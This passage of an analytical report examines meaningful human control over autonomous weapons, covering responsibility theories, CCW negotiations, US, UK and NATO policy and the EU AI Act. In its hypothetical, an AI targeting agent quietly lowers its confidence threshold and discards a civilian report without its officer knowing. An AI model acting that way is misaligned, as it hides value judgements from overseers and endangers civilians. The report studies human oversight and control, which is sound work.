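These replies are attempts to identify a responsible person after the killing, while the demand for meaningful human control is partly an attempt to ensure beforehand that there will be one. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco lists the group's three elements: adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive action by a human to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

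Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more exact form in 2018. Wood (2026), a philosopher who disagrees with part of their theory, quotes their two conditions, which in plainer words are:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank.
- **Tracing:** what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

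Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can serve as a test case. It identifies targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. It could be controlled in two ways.

In the first case, an operator sits in a distant cabin with no picture of the target. A light comes on when the weapon finds a match, and she always presses the button that lets it attack. In the second case, a planner who knows about the weapon's weakness studies maps and patrol reports. He chooses a stretch of valley with no farms or building sites, limits the attack to an hour after midnight, and sets the weapon to deactivate itself afterwards. He then goes to bed and does not supervise the attack.

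| | Button-presser (in the loop) | Planner (out of the loop) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking** | Fails: a combine harvester turns on the light too, and she presses either way | Met, as long as the only heavy vehicles there are enemy tanks |
| **Tracing** | Fails: she doesn't know what turns on the light | Met: he knows the weakness, chose the limits and answers for the order |

The conditions require only one suitable person, so the weapon in the first case may still be under meaningful control if the officer who set its search area was as careful as the planner. The person pressing the button would then add nothing to that control, though she could if she had a camera and a minute to look.

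The planner's control can lapse while he sleeps. A farmer may drive a combine harvester through the valley at midnight to beat the rain, or a tank crew may surrender, which the weapon can't detect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they can't adjust to everything around them that matters morally.

Wood thinks this asks too much of a machine. His office thermostat is under his control even though it can't respond to a visiting colleague's illness that makes cold rooms dangerous. If he forgets to turn up the heat, the failure is his. He also says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun and is using it criminally.

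That last example shows the problem with dropping the tracking condition. The man is to blame for where the bullets land, so tracing is enough to close the responsibility gap. But people also demand control over weapons to protect bystanders, and a definition of control that includes firing blindly doesn't protect them. Wood's objection is fairer if tracking has to come from the machine alone. If it can come from the machine and the planner together, the thermostat's owner can supply the tracking by remembering his colleague.

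### The person who takes the blame

An operator with little real power over an automated system risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when the system fails, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the system's makers and managers.

DiNapoli illustrates the idea with the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew's complacency and overconfidence, and charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the ship was using, a sailor at one station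 could take over the steering without the agreement of the sailor at another. Control had moved to a different station by accident, and the confused crew turned into the tanker's path while trying to get it back. According to reporting that DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or installing the system faced any known consequences.

The captain had far more authority than someone who only presses a button, and the crew did make mistakes, so this isn't a pure case. The unfairness was in how the blame was divided.

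Trabucco describes a fictional case in which an armed drone finds enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that it will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone attacks without an answer, killing six noncombatants. Public discussion turns to whether the operator had control. But two other people had much longer than 15 seconds to think: a campaign planner, who had authorised the drone to strike by itself in remote areas, and a designer, who had presumably decided what it would do if nobody answered.

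A law that required a human to approve every attack could therefore close the responsibility gap on paper, since there would always be someone to put on trial. But it would do so by creating a crumple zone, because the person tried would often be the wrong one.

### How much control is enough?

Amoroso and Tamburrini think the answer should vary with the weapon and its use. They want humans to do three jobs in every case: prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, be people whom a criminal court can hold to account, and ensure that moral agents make the decisions about life and death. By default, a human would have to choose the target, either unaided or from a program's list, which corresponds to Noel Sharkey's levels 1 and 2. States could agree on exceptions that depend on what a weapon attacks, where, and how it works. The exceptions they suggest would look like this:

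| Situation | The least a human must do |
|---|---|
| Defence against incoming shells and missiles | Watch and be able to veto |
| A target that planners chose in advance | Approve, after checking that nothing relevant has changed |
| People or crewed vehicles in a place without civilians | Approve, after checking for surrender |

They would rule out attacks with no further human involvement unless the limits on area and time were tight enough to reliably trace each targeting decision to a person. Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm would usually need more control because they are harder to predict.

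The strict default is sensible because it applies whenever states disagree about a new weapon, but it also gives states with advanced weapons a reason not to sign. Amoroso and Tamburrini's examples of places without civilians, deserts and the high seas, are too optimistic, since herders cross deserts and fishing crews work at sea. But their approach has some support in military practice. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile, which searched for its own targets within a marked area, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a human select the target with a laser.

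DiNapoli would stop sorting weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. He objects that these terms are ambiguous about which actions the loop includes, don't distinguish an alert operator from an inattentive one, and draw attention away from designers and testers. He would replace them with a single standard, under which control is generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can exercise this control by designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and less control of one kind requires more of another.

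DiNapoli's complaints are fair, but the standard doesn't specify how many successful trials an army would need to replace an operator, or whether any number would be enough. He also keeps two of the old loop categories under other names, describing his second and third kinds of control as roughly a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The old terms still indicate what happens if the human does nothing, though not whether the human's involvement is useful.

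He is also inconsistent about why human control is needed. He doubts that machines will always be worse at applying the law, and argues that humans are needed because they can recognise the enemy's humanity. In his example, a drone lawfully kills a group of fighters and some civilians nearby, when a human might have waited until the fighters had gone another block and killed only them. But he also counts thorough design and testing as human control, even though an engineer who finished work on the drone years earlier can't show mercy during the attack.

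Wood goes further, arguing that control over the wider system can be enough by itself. An army can limit a weapon's range and warhead, the area and hours of its mission, and the signs it uses to identify a target. Wood adopts another scholar's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules the weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks humans need to be only in the policy loop. He argues that if they had to control every attack, armies would have to give up missile defences they have used for decades.

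Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a similar Dutch policy that places human control at the planning stage. They accept it for targets whose position planners know, but not for a weapon that hunts for hours among civilians, because the state would still have a duty of care but no means to carry it out. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a planner checks that a valley is empty, and civilian vehicles then enter it at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that none has entered after *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/10). That is 98% after ten minutes, 90% after an hour and 41% after nine hours, which is how long Israel's Harpy NG can circle in search of enemy radars. If the search area were twice as large and vehicles entered it twice as often, the nine-hour figure would fall to 17%.

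Wood also wants narrow limits on area and time, so he and his critics may agree about most well-planned missions. They disagree about a drone sent to destroy any tank in a farming valley for a week. Amoroso and Tamburrini would say that no human has meaningful control over it. DiNapoli would probably ask whether a supervisor could correct it in time. On Wood's account, an officer who knew that the drone might hit a combine harvester would still control it, but might be using it recklessly. Recklessness is enough to convict the officer, but a conviction doesn't protect the farmer from being hit.

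### When software interprets the order

All three answers assume that people decide what to look for. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines AI agents that could take over part of that work before anyone has picked a weapon. Such an agent uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to interpret an order given in plain language. It breaks the order into smaller goals, directs sensors, sorts conflicting reports, and changes the plan using stored information from earlier missions. It can also decide when to ask a human for help.

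Suppose an officer orders such an agent to stop the mortar fire from the valley by the farm. The agent sets itself the goal of finding where the crew stores its shells, and sends a drone to watch the barn. It discards a report of a family sheltering there because the report is six hours old. Shade from the trees has interfered with identifications there before, so it accepts 90% confidence instead of the usual 95%. It then recommends attacking the barn, and the officer looks at the evidence on the screen and approves.

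The officer is in the loop, but the agent has made most of the choices that explain why the barn was hit. It also made a value judgement when it lowered the confidence threshold from 95% to 90%, and the officer may never find out. By the threshold formula *k*/(*k* + 1), an army that attacks at 95% confidence treats a wrongful killing as about as bad as 19 missed targets, and at 90% as about as bad as nine, so the agent has more than halved the weight given to a wrongful killing.

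Davidovic sets a modest minimum for human judgement: it must help explain why a target was struck. She compares the military officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left out his alibi. The police's choice of evidence explains the wrongful charge better than the prosecutor's signature does. She also does not think people could supervise such an AI agent in real time, because they would need another AI to keep up with it.

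Human staff also interpret orders and leave out information, as the outdated database entry behind the strike on the school in Minab showed, so the objection to agents can't rest on filtering alone. But an investigator can at least ask an intelligence officer why a report was missing, and a court can try the officer for hiding it. When an agent does the filtering, the tracing condition loses that link to a responsible person. Davidovic's claim about supervision is also too sweeping. Nobody could follow every step the agent takes, but a reviewer with an hour could look at a new picture of the barn and read the reports the agent had discarded.

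Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. But the US Department of War's January strategy calls for agents in battle management, and days later its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She proposes, among other things, new kinds of testing and putting some of the agent's rules in fixed code, which a language model can't reinterpret. Fixed code could hold the confidence threshold at 95%, for example. She also warns against relying on a final human sign-off that does nothing for safety or responsibility.

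### A technical or a normative demand?

The demand for meaningful human control is a response to both technical and ethical limits. The first role Amoroso and Tamburrini give a human, preventing malfunctions from harming civilians, would be unnecessary if the machine never erred. Tracking is also mostly technical, since a perfect machine would respond to a white shirt or a family in the barn. Missy Cummings's proposal to certify weapons directly addresses the technical part of the demand.

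Responsibility is harder to classify. The responsibility gap is a technical limit in the sense that a machine that never erred would not attack a surrendering crew, so no one would need to be blamed for such an attack. But Sparrow's first step requires someone to be responsible for every death in war, including lawful ones. A perfect drone would still kill people, and someone should have to answer for the decision to send it. This requirement passes the perfect-machine test, so it is normative, but the planner who went to bed can meet it as well as an operator watching a screen.

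The remaining job of human supervision is to ensure that a moral agent decides who lives and dies. This job is also normative, and it is the only one that might require a person to select the man in the ditch as a target even if the drone were perfect. It rests on the arguments about dignity and moral judgement, which are weaker than the argument for having someone who can be held accountable for his death.

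## What law and military policy require

International humanitarian law contains no general rule that a human must be in the loop for each attack. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that this law already applies to autonomous weapons, but states have yet to agree on rules made specifically for them. The existing law binds every party to an armed conflict and requires the people who plan and carry out attacks to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. An officer who marks a target area on a map has the same legal duties as a soldier who watches the target on a screen.

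By the perfect-machine test, those duties set both technical and ethical limits. Better software could enable a weapon to comply with them, but the duties would still fall on people.

States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review each new weapon and determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye have not joined, although the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own rules. The protocol's review duty mostly concerns technical limits, because the result depends on what the weapon can do. The duty is loosely defined, and the protocol does not specify how many trials a review needs. After a software update, a weapon can also behave differently from the version an army's lawyers approved.

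The Martens clause is the part of existing law closest to an ethical limit. It is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it in 1899, and the preamble to the CCW repeats it. Under the clause, civilians and combatants remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that killing by machine offends both, an argument that would apply even to a perfect machine. But lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only helps to interpret other rules. States that wanted to ban blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines wrote treaties instead of relying on the clause.

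### The experts' report of September 2026

The CCW already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and many states want to add one on autonomous weapons. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts met for 30 days to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The date is partly a formality, because In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock" that evening, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

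The report is not binding, and it differs from its earlier drafts. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report separately from draft reports of 7 July and 3 September and from two earlier working texts. The older of the two working texts, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, is not an agreement, though it is easy to mistake for one. It opens by stating that the group "provisionally found consensus" on its wording, but the same sentence adds that nothing was agreed until everything was.

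The table compares that draft with the adopted report. Its right-hand column relies on what participants and observers have reported about the final text.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Keeps a requirement of control and human judgement |
| Law that applies | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Only humanitarian law |
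| Ethics | Commanders to give ethical considerations due regard | No reference |
| Design and development | Designers and developers to take the rules into account | No reference |
| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain from making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Paragraph removed on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not named together; the July draft required all four | No reference |
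| Type of target | Military objects only | Limit already gone by July |

Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed many "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

In den Bosch explains in the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) why he removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had, so he left the subject to future negotiations. The deletion matters most in peacetime. Existing law already forbids armies to use an inherently indiscriminate weapon, but a rule on manufacture and transfer would apply while a company was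 still building or exporting it.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch read out how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, the description depends on what a system "is capable of" rather than its purpose or main function. An army therefore probably couldn't remove a drone such as the Altius from the category by ordering its crews to approve every attack, although such an order can change a weapon's category under the American directive.

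He also explained that "specific group of targets", a phrase close to the American wording, means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If an officer sends a drone after six tanks that a scout has just seen near the farm, the officer has determined the group. If the order is to attack any tank in the valley, the software selects which ones to hit, and the drone counts as an autonomous weapon. This explanation is clearer than the American text, but it doesn't settle the case of the swarm that arrives after the tanks have scattered. It is also unclear how to reconcile the two explanations when a drone that could select its own targets pursues only the officer's six tanks.

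### Human judgement and control

The central provision of the December draft required human judgement and control to ensure that an autonomous weapon's use and effects comply with the law. Roughly, judgement means deciding whether an attack is lawful, and control means being able to make the weapon's effects match that decision. An officer with judgement but no control might correctly forbid attacks near the barn but be unable to keep the drone away from it.

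American and Turkish diplomats both referred to the final wording as "control and human judgment". Because "human" comes after "control" in that phrase, it does not necessarily apply to the control, but Human Rights Watch still interprets the report as requiring both from humans. Italy said that people can exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly".

Just before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the provision's references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. It added that nobody should read them as "requiring constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Türkiye takes the word "must" in the text to restate duties that each state already has. It also reserved its position as a state that is not party to the 1977 protocol.

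Türkiye's statement does not bind other states, but it seems right that the text does not require constant control. Under the December draft, which was stronger than the text that states adopted, limits set in advance counted as a way of ensuring control. A weapon could therefore satisfy the provision without a human in the loop for an individual attack, if people had set suitable limits beforehand. Türkiye's claim that the text adds no duties is also plausible, since states agreed to the elements without giving them legal force.

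The provision treats human control as a means of complying with the law, so it rests largely on a technical limit. It is also partly normative, since the December draft explicitly stated that humanitarian law imposes its duties on people, not machines. The deleted reference to ethical considerations could have supported a broader normative limit, such as an objection to machines killing even lawful targets.

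### Predictable effects

The December draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Whether a weapon passes this test depends on where it is used as well as on its design. Wood's anti-tank weapon, which can't distinguish a tank from a bulldozer, might pass in an empty valley but fail beside a building site.

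The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) linked this prohibition to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC wanted the final report to keep the July draft's requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability because they would help put the prohibition into practice. A rule that a weapon's effects must be predictable is hard to enforce without some standard for how reliably the weapon recognises its targets. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text still restricts weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law but drops all four terms.

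In den Bosch also softened a related passage on 3 September. An earlier version would have required states to ensure that people understand what a weapon can do. He thought that was difficult to guarantee, so the new version required only that people *can* understand it. An army might meet this weaker requirement by providing an accurate manual, even if the commander never reads it.

These are mostly technical requirements. Limits on the mission deal with the uncertainty that even perfect recognition would leave.

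### Limits on targets, duration and area

The December draft listed ways in which states should keep a weapon's effects under control:

- Restrict the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements.
- Stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
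- Keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The limit on engagements is the least discussed of these, but it can make a large difference. Suppose each attack by a swarm has an independent 2% chance of hitting the wrong target. The chance of at least one such error is 10% after five attacks and 64% (1 − 0.98^50) after 50. If the errors have a common cause, such as an old map that shows a school as a barracks, all 50 attacks might hit the wrong target. A cap of five would give people a chance to discover the mistake before the other 45 attacks.

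The third measure in the list uses the wording "and/or", so it would have allowed a drone that nobody could recall, as long as the drone eventually destroyed itself.

It is much less clear which of these limits states finally accepted. In den Bosch said that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, and Italy welcomed measures that put the two concepts into practice. But Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying them. Evidently only some of the measures survived, so it would be unsafe to cite the December limits on duration and area as agreed international rules.

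In the last hours before adoption, states may have dropped the limit on a weapon changing its own mission. Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph about mission parameters on the day of adoption, but a week later France listed that subject among the missing elements. If the paragraph was removed, states lost a rule that might have applied to the AI agent in Davidovic's argument, which could lower its own confidence threshold from 95% to 90%.

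The limits on time and area partly pass the perfect-machine test, because better recognition doesn't update an officer's outdated judgement. The restriction to military objects is a more technical limit, since its main purpose in the draft was to reduce harm to civilians.

### Two more years of talks

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made a similar proposal, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV. No major military power led that proposal.

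The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The word "develop" allows the talks to end in guidelines or a political declaration. The possibility of a binding instrument is "still open", according to Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, quoted in Anews. Even if states agree on a binding protocol in 2028, it will bind only those that accept it, and CCW protocols enter into force six months after 20 states have accepted them.

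The statements that governments made in September show how far apart they were.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, South Africa, Switzerland | Begin negotiations; Switzerland would combine binding and non-binding parts |
| France | A mandate to negotiate would be acceptable, but so would another that commands consensus |
| United States | Several more years on how existing law applies, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges of practice |
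| Russia | No additional prohibitions; each state decides how humans control its weapons |
| India | Continue structured discussions without stigmatising new technology |
| China | Develop rules under the CCW, with a mandate acceptable to all |
| Türkiye | No step towards a binding instrument |

China's position is harder to place than the table suggests. In 2022 it supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it described them as indiscriminate and impossible to stop once started, among other things. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a country would give up little by agreeing to such a ban.

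Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. The 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 members, about 55%, but any one member can block consensus. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could be stricter and agreed faster, but the United States and Russia, which never joined the mine ban, would probably stay out. South Africa, which wants a binding text, warned in September against moving the talks for fear of splitting states into rival groups.

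Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The law does already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it doesn't specify how long a drone may search before a person must check the area again. Without an agreed limit, each army interprets its general duties for itself, and officers facing an enemy with looser limits have a reason to relax their own.

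### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the department's personnel, but the department can rewrite it and other countries cannot enforce it.

The American government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" in a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, and the appropriate level of human judgement can vary between weapons and missions. The Service explains that human judgement can mean involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not mean manual control. The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor always requires a human in the loop.

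This flexibility has a reasonable basis. The 2018 paper noted that an operator who approves a machine's recommendations by reflex is in the loop but exercises little judgement. But the phrase gives little guidance in a dispute. An officer who wants a drone to search for a week and a lawyer who would allow ten minutes can each call their choice appropriate.

Other parts of the directive are firmer. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. The United States thus already sets itself limits much like those in the December draft.

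Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Some supervised weapons are exempt, including those that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, but only if they target objects rather than people. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The rules on testing, time and area mostly address technical limits. The requirement for human judgement also has an ethical basis, because the directive makes the people who authorise or operate a weapon responsible for using it lawfully. The extra scrutiny for weapons that target people could be justified on technical or ethical grounds.

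The United States is stricter about nuclear weapons. It promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. A law passed in 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. Neither commitment has an exception for accurate software, so both work as normative limits, although false alarms such as the one Petrov faced are also a technical reason for them.

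### The American revision

The targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg described as giving AI a bigger role in setting targets, can't override the directive. American commanders are expected to follow doctrine but may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. Still, the doctrine defines a human "in the loop" as someone who initiates an action, which could affect how staff understand their task. If "action" means a drone's whole mission rather than each attack, the person who launches the drone satisfies the definition and may never see the target. A commander's report that a human was in the loop therefore wouldn't show whether someone started each attack.

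The directive is under revision. The June presidential memorandum allowed 90 days, which ended on 3 September, and the 2023 wording applies until the department issues a replacement. The department could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still loosen the policy considerably by weakening the senior review, the restriction of the exemption to objects, or the rule on time and area. A useful comparison of the two versions would start with those three provisions.

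A senator who objects to a revision, as Ruben Gallego did in his letter to the Secretary of Defense, can't block it alone. Congress already requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change to the directive, and to report each year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Those laws keep Congress informed but don't set the policy. A provision in the Senate's defence bill could go further by writing a requirement into law, which the department could not change. It would bind commanders only after both chambers passed the same text and the bill became law.

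### British and NATO wording

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), published by Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the limits within which a weapon operates, so British policy does not always require a human in the loop either. Like the American directive, it is government policy, and ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament.

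The British wording was close to the December draft's, and "context-appropriate" has the same weakness as "appropriate". The wording rules out a weapon with no suitable human involvement, however accurate the weapon is, which suggests a normative limit. But a person can satisfy it by setting limits before launch, so the policy could allow the drone that searches a valley for the man in the ditch.

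For years Britain also avoided specifying which weapons it meant. A House of Lords committee urged the government in *Proceed with Caution* (2023) to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined. In September 2026 Britain joined the consensus on the CCW experts' description. The change is modest because the description commits nobody to a ban and states may still modify it, but British officials can no longer object that they lack a common description to work from. At the preparatory meeting, Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and did not call for treaty negotiations.

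NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021 as a political commitment, not a treaty. The principle of responsibility commits them to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. This requirement is mainly normative, because someone must be responsible even for a system that works perfectly. The principle of governability commits them to appropriate interaction between people and machines, and to the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This requirement is technical, because a system that never behaved in unintended ways would not need to be shut down for that reason.

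The other NATO principles include reliability, explainability and traceability, three of the four terms that disappeared from the CCW text. The United States and Türkiye had therefore accepted these ideas within the alliance five years earlier. They were easier to accept in NATO because its principles apply to AI generally and let each member decide what they require of a particular weapon.

### Two people for one face

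Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is an example of a more detailed rule on human supervision. It covers "high-risk" civilian systems, including some that employers use to select job applicants and some that banks use to assess credit. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not apply to the drone at the farm.

Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these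 requirements cover much of what a supervisor needs to catch errors, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for a decision.

It also does not generally require a human in the loop. The amount of oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and someone who watches the system and can stop it may be enough.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station camera with a wanted list. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This puts two humans in the loop for the action, but the software can still search thousands of faces without anyone's approval.

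The word "separately" matters because a second checker who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it. Even separate checks aren't fully independent when both people compare the same two photographs, because the software's false matches will often be people who look alike. A checker with other evidence, such as the wanted person's height or whereabouts, would add more than another person comparing the same photographs.

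The Act's preamble justifies the two-person check by the serious consequences of an incorrect match, which makes the check a technical limit. The preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and treats automatic logging of both checks as sufficient. Such a log can show that two people confirmed the match, but not whether either examined it carefully.

EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or deportation. A different article largely bans the police from using live remote identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people. The ban rests more on ethical grounds than the two-person requirement does, since software that never confused two faces would make mass surveillance easier.

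Unlike the CCW report, Article 14 is binding law with a starting date, but the EU has postponed that date. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to remote biometric identification from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for remote biometric identification and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies that break the rules once they apply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

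## Placing the human in particular weapons

Some weapons need a person to approve each attack. With others, a person does more good earlier, when staff choose the target or mark a boundary on a map. The design procedure below is a synthesis of the technical and normative limits on autonomous weapons, and no army or treaty prescribes it. The designer splits the job into its functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and asks four questions about each:

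1. Can the sensor resolve the distinction this function depends on, at the distances and in the weather where the weapon will operate?
2. Have testers proven that the software makes that distinction reliably in those conditions?
3. Could a human add information or judgement in the time available, and act on it?
4. Does a law, policy or ethical commitment reserve the decision for a person, whatever the other answers are?

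If the sensor and the software are both good enough and no rule reserves the decision for a person, the machine can perform the function. If either falls short, a person has to do the work or check it, provided that the person can improve the result in time. When neither the machine nor a person can do it well enough, the army has to restrict the conditions in which it uses the weapon or do without it. A rule that reserves a decision for a person also requires that the person be able to make it. If an attack leaves three seconds for that decision, the rule forbids the attack, because a hurried press of a button doesn't meet the requirement.

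The designer then chooses where the human acts.

| Where the human acts | What the human can settle there | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Whether a building or unit is a lawful target | Current information from more than one source |
| Launch | Whether to attack now | Little changing before the weapon arrives |
| Limits of area and time | What the weapon could possibly hit | The area staying as the officer expected |
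| Approval | Whether to attack this particular target | A working link, enough time and a view of the target |
| Veto | Whether to stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead | The same, plus constant attention |
| Abort | Whether to break off after release | A link that lasts almost until impact |

One weapon can use several of these. Acting early gives people more time, and acting late gives them fresher information.

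Before fielding the weapon, the designer should also write down what evidence would justify moving the human. The software needs enough trials in the conditions of use. To test a reviewer, testers can plant known errors among the proposals. A reviewer who catches 30 of 50 is worth keeping in that role, but one who catches three needs more time, another camera or a different role. Evidence can also justify returning work to people, as when an enemy adopts camouflage that the trials never included. None of this applies to a decision that an ethical rule reserves for a person.

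### Three levers

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sort the means of controlling an autonomous weapon into three types, which work like levers:

- **Limits on the weapon** cover the type of target, the area and duration of the search, the size of the explosion, and a fail-safe that shuts the weapon down when it malfunctions or strays.
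- **Limits on where it is used** keep civilians and the weapon apart. At sea, a navy can declare an exclusion zone. On land, soldiers can put up fences and warning signs, as armies already do around some anti-vehicle mines.
- **Human interaction during use** means that people supervise the weapon and can veto an attack, take over or switch it off.

When one form of control is weak, the others have to be stricter. An enemy can prevent human interaction by jamming the radio link, so the user has to assume this will happen and set limits on the weapon and the place before launch. People are too slow to respond to a salvo of missiles, so this also requires tighter limits on the weapon and the place.

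Limiting a weapon to certain types of target works best when those targets are military by nature, such as incoming missiles. A weapon programmed to attack bridges would need someone watching, because a bridge may no longer be a military target if troops have stopped using it.

Boulanin and colleagues treat the attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, because everything in the area that fits its target profile is then in danger. Others treat it as starting only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If the attack starts at activation, an officer who switches on a drone over a valley for an hour has to assess the whole valley for the whole hour, before anyone knows which tank the drone will find. That is demanding, but the legal duty then applies while the officer can still act on it.

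They expect most weapons to need all three levers. A weapon aimed at objects might do without live supervision in a few narrow cases. For weapons aimed at people, they think supervision or direct control is probably always necessary, since a person's status can change at any moment.

### A ship under missile attack

A ship's radar has to distinguish missiles from aircraft. Speed alone isn't enough, because an airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second and many anti-ship missiles fly only slightly faster. But these missiles usually fly towards the ship a few metres above the waves, while an airliner flies about ten kilometres up. A target profile that combines speed, height and course can distinguish the two well in open sea.

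A person can add very little once a fast missile is close, because an operator who needs about 11 seconds may have only nine. No widely accepted rule reserves the decision to fire for a human either, because the missile carries nobody. The machine can therefore detect, decide and fire on its own, and the human's main work comes earlier.

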